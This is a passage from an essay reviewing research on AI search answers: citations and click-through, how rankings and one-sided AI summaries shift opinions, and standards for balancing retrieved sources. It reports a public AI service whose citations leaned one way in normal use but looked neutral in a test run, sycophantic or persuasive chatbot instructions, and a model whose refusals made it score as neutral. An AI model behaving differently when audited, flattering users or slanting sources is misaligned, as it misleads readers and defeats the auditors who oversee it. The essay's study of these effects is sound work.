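If people skip citations because opening them is a nuisance, a better layout might help. He and Liu randomly assigned their essay writers to one of four:

- a collapsible list, which stayed closed until the reader opened it
- a card that appeared when the reader hovered over a citation
- a list of sources at the foot of each answer
- a sidebar that kept each source level with the sentence citing it

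The layout changed how people looked at sources. Those with the sidebar or the list at the foot hovered over source cards about 26 to 33 times on average, compared with five or six times for the others. But people with the collapsible list opened sources most often, 4.5 times on average, and those with the hover cards opened them least often, 1.2 times. A preview may satisfy readers who would otherwise have opened the page. It can show them that a source is a restaurant association, but not what the association's report leaves out.

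The layouts made no measurable difference to how transparent people found the assistant, how much they trusted it or how confident they felt. They may have affected people's reasoning. An AI system graded the essays for skills such as combining sources and avoiding fallacies. As the number of citations in the assistant's answers rose, the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the collapsible group's. The published estimates imply that the sidebar group scored lower below roughly 18 citations and higher above that. This is weak evidence, because the number of citations depended partly on how people used the assistant, and people who asked it more questions may have differed in other ways.

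Prompts to think critically haven't clearly increased checking either. *MetaCues* (2026) tested such prompts in AI searches about music and social media. The prompts made no significant difference to average click-through rates, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.27 across the groups and topics.

Moving the whole summary might do more to increase clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with overviews at the top may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, participants whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches, which suggests that users would lose little if the summary were less prominent. Google has instead started making the links inside overviews more prominent. Agarwal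 told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the effect of this change was not yet known.

### Can a few people check for everyone?

Defenders of grounding can reply that most readers don't need to check. Few newspaper readers check a quotation with the minister quoted, but reporters know that a misquoted minister will complain. Journalists, rival parties and researchers can examine public citations, which have already made large audits possible. Grounding could therefore make a system easier to hold to account even if 99 readers in 100 never click a citation.

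This is a good reply, but it works only under certain conditions. The first is that checkers see the same citations as readers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares the citations that a public AI service gave in normal use with those from a test run a few days apart. Both used the same model and questions and nearly the same instructions. In normal use, the service's citations leaned to the right of the population. They drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, an alternative Icelandic outlet that experts had flagged, and never included RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. In the test, the citations were politically neutral, Útvarp Saga was rare and RÚV appeared regularly, so an auditor who had seen only the test would have found nothing wrong. The two runs collected citations in different formats, which may account for the difference.

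The sources an AI Overview cites also change from one search to the next, as Grossman and colleagues found when they ran the same query twice. This makes it very hard to confirm one reader's complaint, but it is less of a problem for measuring slant, because an auditor can repeat the questions and average the results. Personalization is harder to deal with, since an auditor would need to imitate many kinds of user.

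Readers who check the sources must also notice what an answer leaves out. A journalist can check a quoted job-loss figure against the Congressional Budget Office's report in a few minutes, but to spot an omitted study, they must already know the research or search for it.

Then someone has to act on what the checkers find. A developer may correct an embarrassing error quickly, especially if a newspaper reports it, but a modest slant is easier to ignore. Users don't seem to put much pressure on developers, judging by the preferences Yang analysed. The findings also have to come out in time, because an audit of an election chatbot published after polling day can help only voters in the next election.

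Finally, newspapers employ many of the people who would check AI answers on readers' behalf, and they have less money for this work when fewer readers click through to their sites. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits from search support the advertising and subscriptions that fund much online content. ChatGPT may add to the problem. Shi and colleagues found that the share of outgoing visits going to sites funded by advertising was 27.5 percentage points smaller for ChatGPT than for Google.

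## What search rankings and AI summaries do to readers' opinions

Few readers open the sources, so most won't check a slanted answer against them. Experiments suggest that such an answer can also change readers' opinions, at least when they know little about the subject. Researchers have shifted people's views within minutes by reordering search results or adding a one-sided AI summary. The most quoted figure for the effect of rankings is easy to misread. None of these experiments tests grounding directly, which would require comparing readers of the same model's answers with and without sources.

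### The order of the results

Robert Epstein, a psychologist, and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments in 2015. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The five experiments included 4,556 undecided voters. In four of the experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Most of the participants had barely heard of them. The participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, and then chose again.

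All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard first and those favouring Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The largest of these experiments had 2,100 participants, and 1,400 of them saw a biased order. Of those 1,400, 701 chose the candidate their results would favour before searching, and 961 did afterwards.

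Epstein and Robertson report that votes for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, a gain of 260 on the original 701. As a share of all 1,400 people, the candidate's support rose by 18.6 percentage points, from 50.1% to 68.6%. Anyone who reads 37.1% as the share of voters who changed their minds will overestimate the effect by a factor of two.

In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds up the gains of two rivals, when anyone rigging a real election would favour only one. She is right that it doesn't give the share of voters who can be swayed, though Epstein and Robertson describe it that way at one point. But it's a reasonable guide to the winning margin. In an even two-way race, each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so a gain of 18.6 points turns a tie into a lead of about 37 points.

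She also points out that the analysis made little use of the control group, where Gillard gained 6 points even though the order of results didn't favour her. When the order was biased in their favour, Gillard gained 25 points and Abbott 13. After correcting for the drift towards Gillard, each gained about 18 or 19 points, so the correction barely changes the average.

The fifth experiment was more realistic. The researchers recruited 2,150 people in India who had not yet voted in the 2014 national election, and gave each one search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters knew the candidates well, and the effect was much smaller. The percentage rise in a candidate's votes also depended heavily on how many he started with. Gandhi and Modi each gained about four points from favourable results, but this was a 25% rise for Gandhi, who started with 115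 votes, and a 7% rise for Modi, who started with 430.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the American experiment in the days before Britain's 2015 election, using David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. Most of the 3,600 participants were Americans. Among the third who saw the search results without any warning, votes for the candidate favoured by the rankings rose by almost the same amount as in the earlier experiment.

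| Experiment | People who saw biased results | Votes for the favoured candidate, before and after | Relative rise | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, US voters | 1,400 | 701 to 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| British election, mostly US participants | 800 | 392 to 545 | 39.0% | 19.1 |
| Indian election, Indian voters | 2,150 | 728 to 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The press often quotes two other figures from the 2015 paper. The first is that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more". In India, the researchers reached 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search company could avoid showing such people a biased list. But removing people who moved away from the candidate while keeping those who moved towards the candidate makes even random changes of mind look like persuasion. The second figure, 80%,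 comes from moderate Republicans in the large American experiment. As Zweig notes, anyone who examines enough small groups will find a striking number in one of them by chance.

### Warnings, and how far the results carry over

The remaining participants in the 2017 experiment saw a warning. With a banner that named the favoured candidate, the relative rise was 22.1% (11 points) instead of 39.0%. With a banner plus a label beside every result, it was 13.8% (6.5 points). People who had the labels spent more time on the 16th result, where the list switched to the other candidate, so the labels seem to have helped them find the opposing case. An AI answer has no equivalent of that 16th result, so readers who want the other side have to ask for it or search again.

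Only 8.1% of people who saw no warning mentioned the bias when the researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered them. Goldman hopes that dissatisfied users will switch to a competitor, but that doesn't help much if so few notice the bias. Those who did notice it moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these people took the ranking as a kind of endorsement.

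The effects are probably smaller in real elections. For the British experiment, the researchers chose the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each man. The lists scored about 2.8 on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 5 (entirely for one candidate). The ordinary Google results in Zhang and colleagues' audit look far less biased, although they were scored on a different scale. Epstein and colleagues call their own result an upper bound.

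Familiarity with the candidates also mattered in the large American experiment, where the relative rise was 38.7% among people who knew little about them and 19.3% among those who knew more. Most adults have heard something about the minimum wage before they search for it. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates.

Every participant voted again within minutes of searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be short-lived, since such changes sometimes last only hours. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen it, and a later study, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports shifts that grow as people see more content with the same bias. In a real campaign, however, people would also see advertisements, debates and newspapers from the other side.

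The basic effect still seems sound. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* cites many full or partial replications. The effect may also matter more for AI search than for a list of links. People in these experiments could have scrolled down to the opposing pages, but if a model reads only the top five results, the ranking determines which pages it can use.

### The reader's own wording

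Users often narrow their own search results, which search companies can also do. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found this across 21 studies with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

Researchers asked people what they believed about six subjects, including nuclear energy and crime, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way. They tended to lean toward the person's own belief, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher (0.34) when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had been trying to confirm what they already thought.

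The wording of a search can have a large effect on opinions, even if most people choose neutral words. In one study, researchers randomly assigned people to google either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) For the other five topics, the difference ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.08 for the health effects of caffeine.

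In a follow-up test on caffeine, researchers gave people different search terms but secretly showed them all the same results. Their opinions didn't differ, so the difference in the earlier test must have come from the results rather than the search terms.

The same thing happened when people read answers from ChatGPT 3.5 instead of Google's results. The gap was about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates. On nuclear energy, it was much smaller than with Google, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view. But on crime rates it was larger than with Google, and these were separate studies, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot or a search engine does more to reinforce the slant of a question.

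People were not good at correcting for this themselves. Running a second search made no difference. When the researchers asked people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their views, the gap on caffeine shrank from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the system worked better. In the study most relevant to AI answers, 793 people asked a custom chatbot, built on ChatGPT, how age affects mental abilities. The researchers had told the model to give the most relevant and accurate answer for half of them, and to be balanced and cover several perspectives for the other half. Both kinds of answer had the same length limit, and people found them about equally useful. Those who read the broader answers ended up with a more favourable view of older people's abilities, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

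Leung and Urminsky think people updated their beliefs because they had seen a wider range of evidence. That's plausible, especially if many of the original questions assumed decline. But the broader answers still moved opinion in a particular direction, and the only change was an instruction from whoever ran the chatbot. If the subject were the minimum wage, both supporters and opponents of a raise would want to know who wrote that instruction.

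The model can also broaden a question before it searches. Microsoft's AI version of Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Tang and colleagues found that retrievers return articles that share a query's lean, and Bing's rewrite removed that lean. So giving a model more discretion can reduce the influence of a reader's preconceptions. But Bing did not broaden questions consistently, and the wording of a question about caffeine still affected what people believed afterwards.

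These studies were mostly about factual questions on which few people have firm opinions. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller changes in strong opinions, which would include many people's views on the minimum wage.

### One-sided summaries

Search engines showed short answers above their results before they had AI Overviews. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested whether an answer box adds to the effect of a biased list of results. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the box clicked on fewer results, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25. The biased list may have left little room for the box to change votes further.

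In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some people saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed only the benefits or only the harms.

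Compared with people who saw no summary, readers moved towards the stance of the summary they saw by 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. The groups that read opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. GPT-4o had written both kinds of summary from the same headlines and snippets, all of which were also on the page, so the experiment gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of selection and emphasis without new facts.

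The effects on policy support were weaker and less consistent. Summaries of harms moved people's views on restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, by 0.23 standard deviations. Summaries of benefits moved them by 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant either, so the results don't establish that warnings persuade people better than reassurance does. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on policy support.

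The sample page in the paper, about raw milk, has no citations in its summary, and the researchers made up the web addresses under the results, so readers had no links to follow. The experiment therefore seems to measure the effect of an uncited summary. Li and Aral found that references raise trust in an answer, so a cited summary might have persuaded more people, but it might also have persuaded fewer if some readers had followed a link and found the other side.

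Xu and colleagues also had to tell GPT-4o to be one-sided. Xia and colleagues audited the summarizers built into browsers and found that neutral articles nearly always received neutral summaries. The effect of a quarter of a standard deviation therefore estimates how much a slanted summary can change readers' opinions, not how much AI Overviews usually change them.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) examined attitudes toward a public policy, ranked-choice voting, in which voters number the candidates in order of preference. Participants received information from an AI search that either favoured or opposed the policy, in a tone that was either neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering and eager to agree). The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, while the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. If this holds more widely, whoever supplies the sources has more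 influence than whoever sets the chatbot's tone.

The two experiments had different results on who is easiest to persuade. In the health experiment, Xu and colleagues generally found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. In the voting experiment, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information, while belief in the "machine heuristic", roughly the idea that machines are more objective than people, made them more susceptible. Both experiments provided some evidence that knowing the subject makes people harder to persuade, though in the health experiment this was clear only for summaries of benefits.

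*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to apply these results directly to the minimum wage. All 483 participants used a search page with an AI overview and listened to an AI-generated podcast, in either order, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the overview. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial subjects, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, immigration and gun control. This suggests that opinions on raw milk and ranked-choice voting are relatively easy to change.

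### Chatbots against search engines and Wikipedia

All these experiments used either material the researchers had deliberately slanted or questions that leaned one way. Two others tested how ordinary chatbots affect people's opinions.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main comparison, 1,147 people researched two of four political subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral without web search, and the others used an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount.

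Their political views changed in much the same way, too. Research of either kind made people agree somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The estimated effect of doing the research was 0.23, and the extra effect of using a chatbot was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.16. A chatbot could therefore have moved political views anywhere from about half as much as a search engine did to about 1.7 times as much.

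Of these studies, this trial comes closest to comparing a model's memory with sources. But it changed both the material and who interpreted it. People with a search engine chose, read and interpreted the pages themselves, while people with a chatbot read a model's account.

In a second comparison, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its standard instructions or with instructions to be persuasive or sycophantic. The special instructions made no measurable difference to what people believed, which is hard to reconcile with the effects of Xu and colleagues' summaries. One possible explanation is that the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the main analysis, which measured whether people got better at telling true statements from false ones. People who ask their own questions may also be harder to steer than people who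 read a fixed paragraph.

The other study did find an effect of ordinary chatbot output. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries on two events in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968. Those who read the summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events, although the information was accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. The effect was modest. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, described it as a change from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal.

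Yale University attributes the shift to leanings that the model picked up in training. That is a likely cause, but the comparison can't rule out others, because a summary and an encyclopedia entry also differ in what they cover and how they are organized. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, either. If its entries on these events lean slightly to the right of the best historical account, the model's summaries could be the more balanced of the two. A third group that read GPT-4o's summary of the Wikipedia entry would have shown whether the difference came from the model's material or from how it told the story.

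### The same model, from memory and from sources

These experiments answer several different questions about influence on readers.

| Study | What differed between readers | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Order of the results; warnings | The web pages |
| Leung and Urminsky (searches on set terms) | Search term, and so the results | The subject |
| Leung and Urminsky (custom chatbot) | Instruction to the model | The model |
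| Xu and colleagues | Presence, stance and position of an AI summary | The search results |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Slant of the information; tone | The policy |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot without web search, or a search engine | The political subjects |
| Yale University | GPT-4o's summary, or Wikipedia's entry | The historical events |

None of these studies keeps the model the same and changes only whether it answers from memory or from documents. Even that comparison would not fully settle the question. If readers of the grounded answer ended up with different opinions, it could be because the model influenced them less or because the documents influenced them more.

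A better experiment would use two models that lean in different directions, or at least by different amounts. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 70B and Gemma 27B, which would be a suitable pair because using the same retriever cut the gap between their political scores from 0.89 to 0.48. That experiment doesn't show whether the gap between their readers' opinions would also have narrowed.

Researchers could test whether grounding reduces a model's influence by randomly assigning people to read an answer about the minimum wage from one of two models, written either from memory or from a shared set of documents. The difference in average opinion between the two models' readers would measure how much the choice of model matters. In a hypothetical example, support for raising the minimum wage averages 4.6 out of 7 among the first model's readers and 4.0 among the second's when both models answer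 from memory. If the averages are 4.3 and 4.2 when both use the documents, grounding has cut the effect of model choice from 0.6 points to 0.1.

The researchers would then repeat the grounded half with documents that lean the other way. If support fell to 3.6 and 3.5, the choice of documents would have changed support by 0.7, more than the choice of model ever did. Grounding would have reduced the models' influence but increased the influence of whoever selected the documents.

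Citations need a separate test, because they might make a grounded answer more convincing even if it is less slanted. Researchers could show some readers the grounded answers with citations and others the same text without them. They should also use many answers from each model, since a single one might be unusually good or bad.

Afterwards, readers should answer separate questions about facts, values and support for a raise. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any change lasted.

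Such an experiment would have to be large, because a change in a gap is harder to detect than the gap itself. Each of the four basic groups would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap of 0.2 standard deviations, and more than 3,000 for a fall of 0.1. Xu and colleagues had about 400 in each of their groups.

The choice of question would also matter. Developers now train many models to withhold a verdict on political issues, so the readers of two such models might hold the same views on average even when both models answer from memory. There would then be no difference between the models for grounding to remove, but readers whose answers drew on different sets of documents could still end up with very different views.

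## Can the selection of sources be balanced, and by whose standard?

Anyone who selects the documents behind an answer needs some idea of what a fair selection is. Engineers can already steer a system fairly precisely towards a given mix of sources, but choosing the mix is harder because several reasonable standards of balance lead to very different selections.

### Four standards, two questions

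A system could give each side equal space, or give each view space in proportion to its public support. It could give more space to experts and strong evidence, or leave the choice to the user.

Suppose a retrieval system has room for ten documents and is asked whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $17 and whether cities should cap rents. Rent caps make a useful comparison because economists tend to be much more sceptical of them than voters are. The table uses hypothetical shares: 60% of the public supports the higher minimum wage, 70% of the public supports rent caps, and 10% of economists support rent caps.

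| Standard | $17 minimum wage | Rent caps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 5 for, 5 against | 5 for, 5 against |
| Public opinion | 6 for, 4 against | 7 for, 3 against |
| Expertise or evidence | The Congressional Budget Office's report and the best studies of jobs, prices and poverty, many of which take no side | 1 for, 9 against |
| User's choice | Whatever the user asks for | Whatever the user asks for |

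A reader could therefore get seven documents in favour of rent caps or only one, and somebody could defend either selection as balanced.

Giving each side equal space requires deciding how many sides there are. Supporters of a $15, a $17 and a $25 minimum wage could count as one side or as three, and counting them as three would cut their opponents' share from a half to a quarter. Equal space also works badly for factual questions. Five documents saying that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 and five saying that it doesn't would mislead most readers.

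Dividing space among views according to their public support suits questions about what people think, but it gives popular arguments more room whether or not they are good. It also requires a poll, and somebody has to choose whose opinions to count and how to word the question.

Weighting sources by evidence works best for the factual part of a question. On the minimum wage, it mostly replaces press releases with research. Weighting by expert opinion is riskier, because experts' policy views depend partly on their values, as Fuchs and colleagues found among labour economists. A housing economist can estimate how many flats a rent cap would keep off the market, but not how much it matters that an elderly tenant can stay in her home.

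Users could choose the perspective themselves, but the system would have to understand their choice. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six retrievers on requests that specified a perspective, such as a right-wing news article on terrorism. The best retriever put the correct article in its top five only 17.6% of the time for news, and the correct claim 52.1% of the time for short arguments. Newer systems may do better, especially if a language model interprets the request first. Users may also choose badly. Leung and Urminsky found that people narrow their results through their choice of search terms, usually unintentionally.

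### Matching the spread of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues want retrieval to represent the range of opinions in proportion to how common each one is. They argue that systems built to find one correct answer treat disagreement as noise. When a seller asks what it costs to post a small parcel, a system should find the official price list and ignore complaints about the price. But those complaints are part of the answer if the seller asks what others think of the price.

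They measure success with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one spread of opinion into another, counting both how much opinion moves and how far. Suppose 60% of the documents in a collection support a higher minimum wage and 40% oppose it, but the retrieved documents split 80% to 20%. To turn the first mix into the second, 20% of the documents would have to move from opposing to supporting. If the two sides are one unit apart, the distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

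On a longer scale, the distance also reflects how strongly people feel. Agrawal and colleagues score opinions from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) in steps of 10. If everyone in the example feels strongly, a fifth of the documents must move 60 points, from −30 to +30, so the distance is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If everyone has a mild opinion, the same fifth moves only 20 points, from −10 to +10, so the distance is 0.2 × 20 = 4. A measure that only compared the shares in each category would give the same result in both cases.

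Much the same team gives a formula for this in a follow-up paper, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*:

distance = sum over the steps of |F(step) − G(step)| × step size

F and G are the shares of documents at or below each step in the two mixes. In the example with strong feelings, these shares are 40% and 20% at every step from −30 to +20. The six differences of 0.2, each multiplied by 10, again add up to 12.

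Agrawal and colleagues tried to make retrieved documents more representative of the whole collection by having a language model read every document in advance. The model recorded what each opinion was about, how positive and strong it was, and some facts about the author. They then split each document into one entry for each subject it discussed. They tested this on forums where sellers discuss an e-commerce platform and on reviews of three hotels, retrieving 20 documents per question.

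The distance fell by 18% for the forums and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the hotels. The best result still left a distance of 6.75, or about two-thirds of a step per document, and the worst left 14.54, or nearly one and a half steps. Five colleagues of the researchers compared 48 pairs of answers about the forums and had to choose the answer in each pair that reflected a more diverse range of opinions. They chose the new system's answer 79% of the time, which shows that the change was noticeable, but not that readers in general would find the answers fairer.

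Much of the gain seems to come from finding documents that are actually about the subject, and the opinion labels may not account for most of it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting the documents by subject without adding the labels produced a wider spread of opinion than the full method. With Mistral Large, the full method did better.

The new system also covered some groups of authors less well. On the forums, the average share of revenue bands represented among the authors fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and the share of experience levels fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that ordinary retrieval had reached more groups partly by returning irrelevant posts. Among relevant posts alone, coverage rose from 42.9% to 47.0% for revenue bands and from 40.5% to 53.3% for experience levels. That is a good explanation, but it also shows that balancing opinions doesn't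 automatically balance the people who hold them. For example, an answer on the minimum wage could include the right share of supporters but quote only economists and no one who earns $7.25 an hour.

A bigger problem for political questions is that the method treats the collection as if it were the population. Hotel reviewers choose to write, and people with very good or very bad experiences write more often. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that matching a biased sample can "lend false authority" to a summary. With the minimum wage, authors may also have financial backing. If a restaurant association publishes 50 pages against a raise, the share of opposing pages in the collection grows, and a system that matches the collection will give opponents more space. A fixed quota for each side, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, would not give them more space.

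### What current retrievers return

Agrawal and colleagues argue that current retrievers handle disagreement badly, citing findings that retrievers favour supporting documents about 58.5% of the time and cover every viewpoint in only 40% of cases. Both figures appear in the original papers, but the conditions under which they were measured affect how they should be interpreted.

The 58.5% reported by Zhao and colleagues is the average for six retrievers on a set of debate topics with equal numbers of supporting and opposing entries. The "documents" in this set are claims that average 11 words, so the result may not hold for full web pages. One retriever's shares of supporting and opposing claims add up to 107.5%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. Correcting it would probably change the average by only about a percentage point.

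"Supporting" here means agreeing with the statement in the query, whatever its politics. A retriever with this tendency would favour sources that back a raise if the query proposed a raise, and sources that back a freeze if it proposed a freeze. In the same paper, a test on news articles found that all six retrievers returned right-wing articles more often than left-wing ones from an evenly balanced collection. Some retrievers succeeded on so few queries that their individual percentages are unreliable.

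In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,200 questions from opinion surveys and debate websites, most with one supporting and one opposing view. They checked whether the top five retrieved passages, each about 100 words long, included every listed view. The best combination of retriever and text collection succeeded on 39.5% of questions, and the worst on 3.9%. Four passages for a proposal and one against would pass this test, so even a perfect score would not mean that views received equal or proportional space.

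On the open web, the missing views were usually available but ranked too low. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers, the pool covered every view for 89% of questions when the passages came from a large snapshot of the web, 81% when they came from pages found through Google, and only 63% when they came from Wikipedia. The retrievers also favoured passages supporting the view expressed in the query, and Tang and colleagues later found the same with partisan queries.

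Newer retrievers have a similar weakness. In *MULTI3IR*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) tested three recent retrievers on open-ended questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One question was why so few foods are blue, which has a biological side and a psychological one. The top ten results covered at most 40% of the perspectives by the more generous of two counts. Coverage rose by 31 to 37 percentage points when the researchers searched for each perspective separately.

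These perspectives are parts of an explanation rather than political positions, but the remedy should work for both. A system could search separately for the case for a minimum-wage increase and the case against it. Somebody would still have to list the positions to search for. When Chen and Choi had GPT-4 suggest perspectives to search for, the share of fully covered questions rose only from 30.6% to 33.7% with one of the better retrievers, and in some other combinations it fell.

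### Reranking towards a target

Developers can also correct the mix after the search, by reranking the documents before the model reads them. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues describe a simple version. They keep liberal and conservative statements in separate collections, find the best match for a question in each, and randomly pass one of the two to the model. The operator sets the odds, such as a 70% chance of passing the conservative document. The political leaning of the answers changes roughly linearly with that percentage, much as it did when Kim and colleagues retrained their retriever.

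The same group extended the method to several documents at once in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They estimated how much each position in the list of documents influences a model's answers. Then they selected the most relevant documents they predicted would keep the average answer within 0.1 of zero, on a scale from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). The table gives their results with five documents per question. Relevance is 1 if the system uses the five best matches among 20 candidates and 0 if it uses the five worst.

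| Model | Ordinary retrieval | After reranking | Relevance after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.88 |

The method brought the scores of three of the four models close to zero, with a modest loss of relevance. It hardly changed the results for Gemma, which had refused to answer a third of the questions under ordinary retrieval. A refusal scores zero, so, as the researchers point out, a system that refused every question would look perfectly neutral.

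"Neutral" here means that a model picks the liberal and the conservative answer equally often across 200 questions. The researchers say this standard follows from how they designed the questions and is not a rule for questions in general. It applies to the answers, not the sources. Kim and colleagues found that a left-leaning model can need right-leaning sources to give neutral answers, so a judgment of balance can depend on whether one counts the answers or the sources.

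The group's test of gender bias raises a similar conflict. In *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues built a collection of biographies, paired with questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman, was a philosopher whose work had impact. They treat choosing men and women equally often as neutral. About three-quarters of the biographies used in the reranking experiment are of men, so a rule that matched the collection would aim for about three men to every woman. The ideal result under either rule would be biased under the other.

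Thakur and colleagues match the selection to the mix of views in the collection. Their reranker adds whichever document brings the selection closest to that mix. The version they matched to each setting cut the Wasserstein distance between the two by 43% for seller forums, 69% for car reviews and 80% for hotel reviews, and some other versions cut it further. They also had five AI models compare answers written from the reranked documents with answers written from ordinary retrieval, using two definitions of fairness. Under the first, an answer was fairer if it reflected how common each view was, and under the second, if it mentioned more views, even if it gave rare ones too much space.

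With five documents per question, the reranker won 34% of comparisons under the proportional definition, while a rival method that spreads documents across the range of opinion won 26%. Many comparisons were ties. When the judges counted viewpoints instead, the reranker's lead shrank to 38% against 35%. An answer that gives a 10% minority a third of the space is misleading under the proportional definition, even though it is generous if the judges count viewpoints.

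### Can publishing the standard help?

Goldman asked what makes one bias better than another, and his objection applies to all of this. The Wasserstein distance can't settle the question, because somebody has to supply the target. They could treat positions as equals by giving each the same space, or treat people as equals by giving each position space in proportion to how many people hold it. Relying on experts or on the user's choice requires judging whom to trust. No calculation shows which of these is right for the minimum wage.

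A published standard is easier to challenge than an unstated one. If an operator announces that it gives each side equal space, critics can dispute the rule and auditors can check whether the system follows it. Publishing one rule for all questions also makes it harder for the operator to pick whichever rule gives the result it wants. For example, an operator that used public opinion to balance sources on rent caps could not quietly switch to expert opinion on free trade, which economists tend to favour more than voters do.

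I think this reply is right, but a one-line promise of "balance" would not be enough.

An auditor would also need to know what counts as a side, which collection the system searches and who labels the documents. Wahl.chat could avoid most of this because German parties publish their programmes under their own names. Web pages aren't labelled by side, and people often disagree about which side a text belongs to, as Kim and colleagues' labellers did. AI labellers are cheaper, but they may have political leanings of their own.

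A good score can also leave unclear what an operator removed beforehand. Thakur and colleagues suggest filtering harmful opinions out of both the target and the candidate documents before matching them. That is sensible for threats and abuse, but if an operator classed every page against a higher minimum wage as harmful, the remaining pages would match the remaining target perfectly. Auditors would therefore need to see the exclusions as well as the score.

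People can reject some standards without agreeing on values. The mix of sources shouldn't depend on whether a user asks if the minimum wage should rise or if it should stay at $7.25. Chen and Choi's retrievers fail that test, and neither side has much reason to defend them. An organization also shouldn't gain space just by publishing the same argument 50 times, which counts against choosing sources on political questions in proportion to their share of the collection.

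A system could also use different standards for different parts of a question, as long as it disclosed this. It could weight sources by the strength of their evidence when estimating the effect on jobs and poverty, then give equal space to the main views on how to weigh those effects. Democrats and Republicans in Congress might both accept that more readily than a rule that favoured either side's verdict, though they could still argue about which views count as the main ones. None of these studies surveyed people with opposing politics about which standard they would accept. Researchers could find out by having supporters and opponents of a raise choose a rule before seeing which documents it returns.
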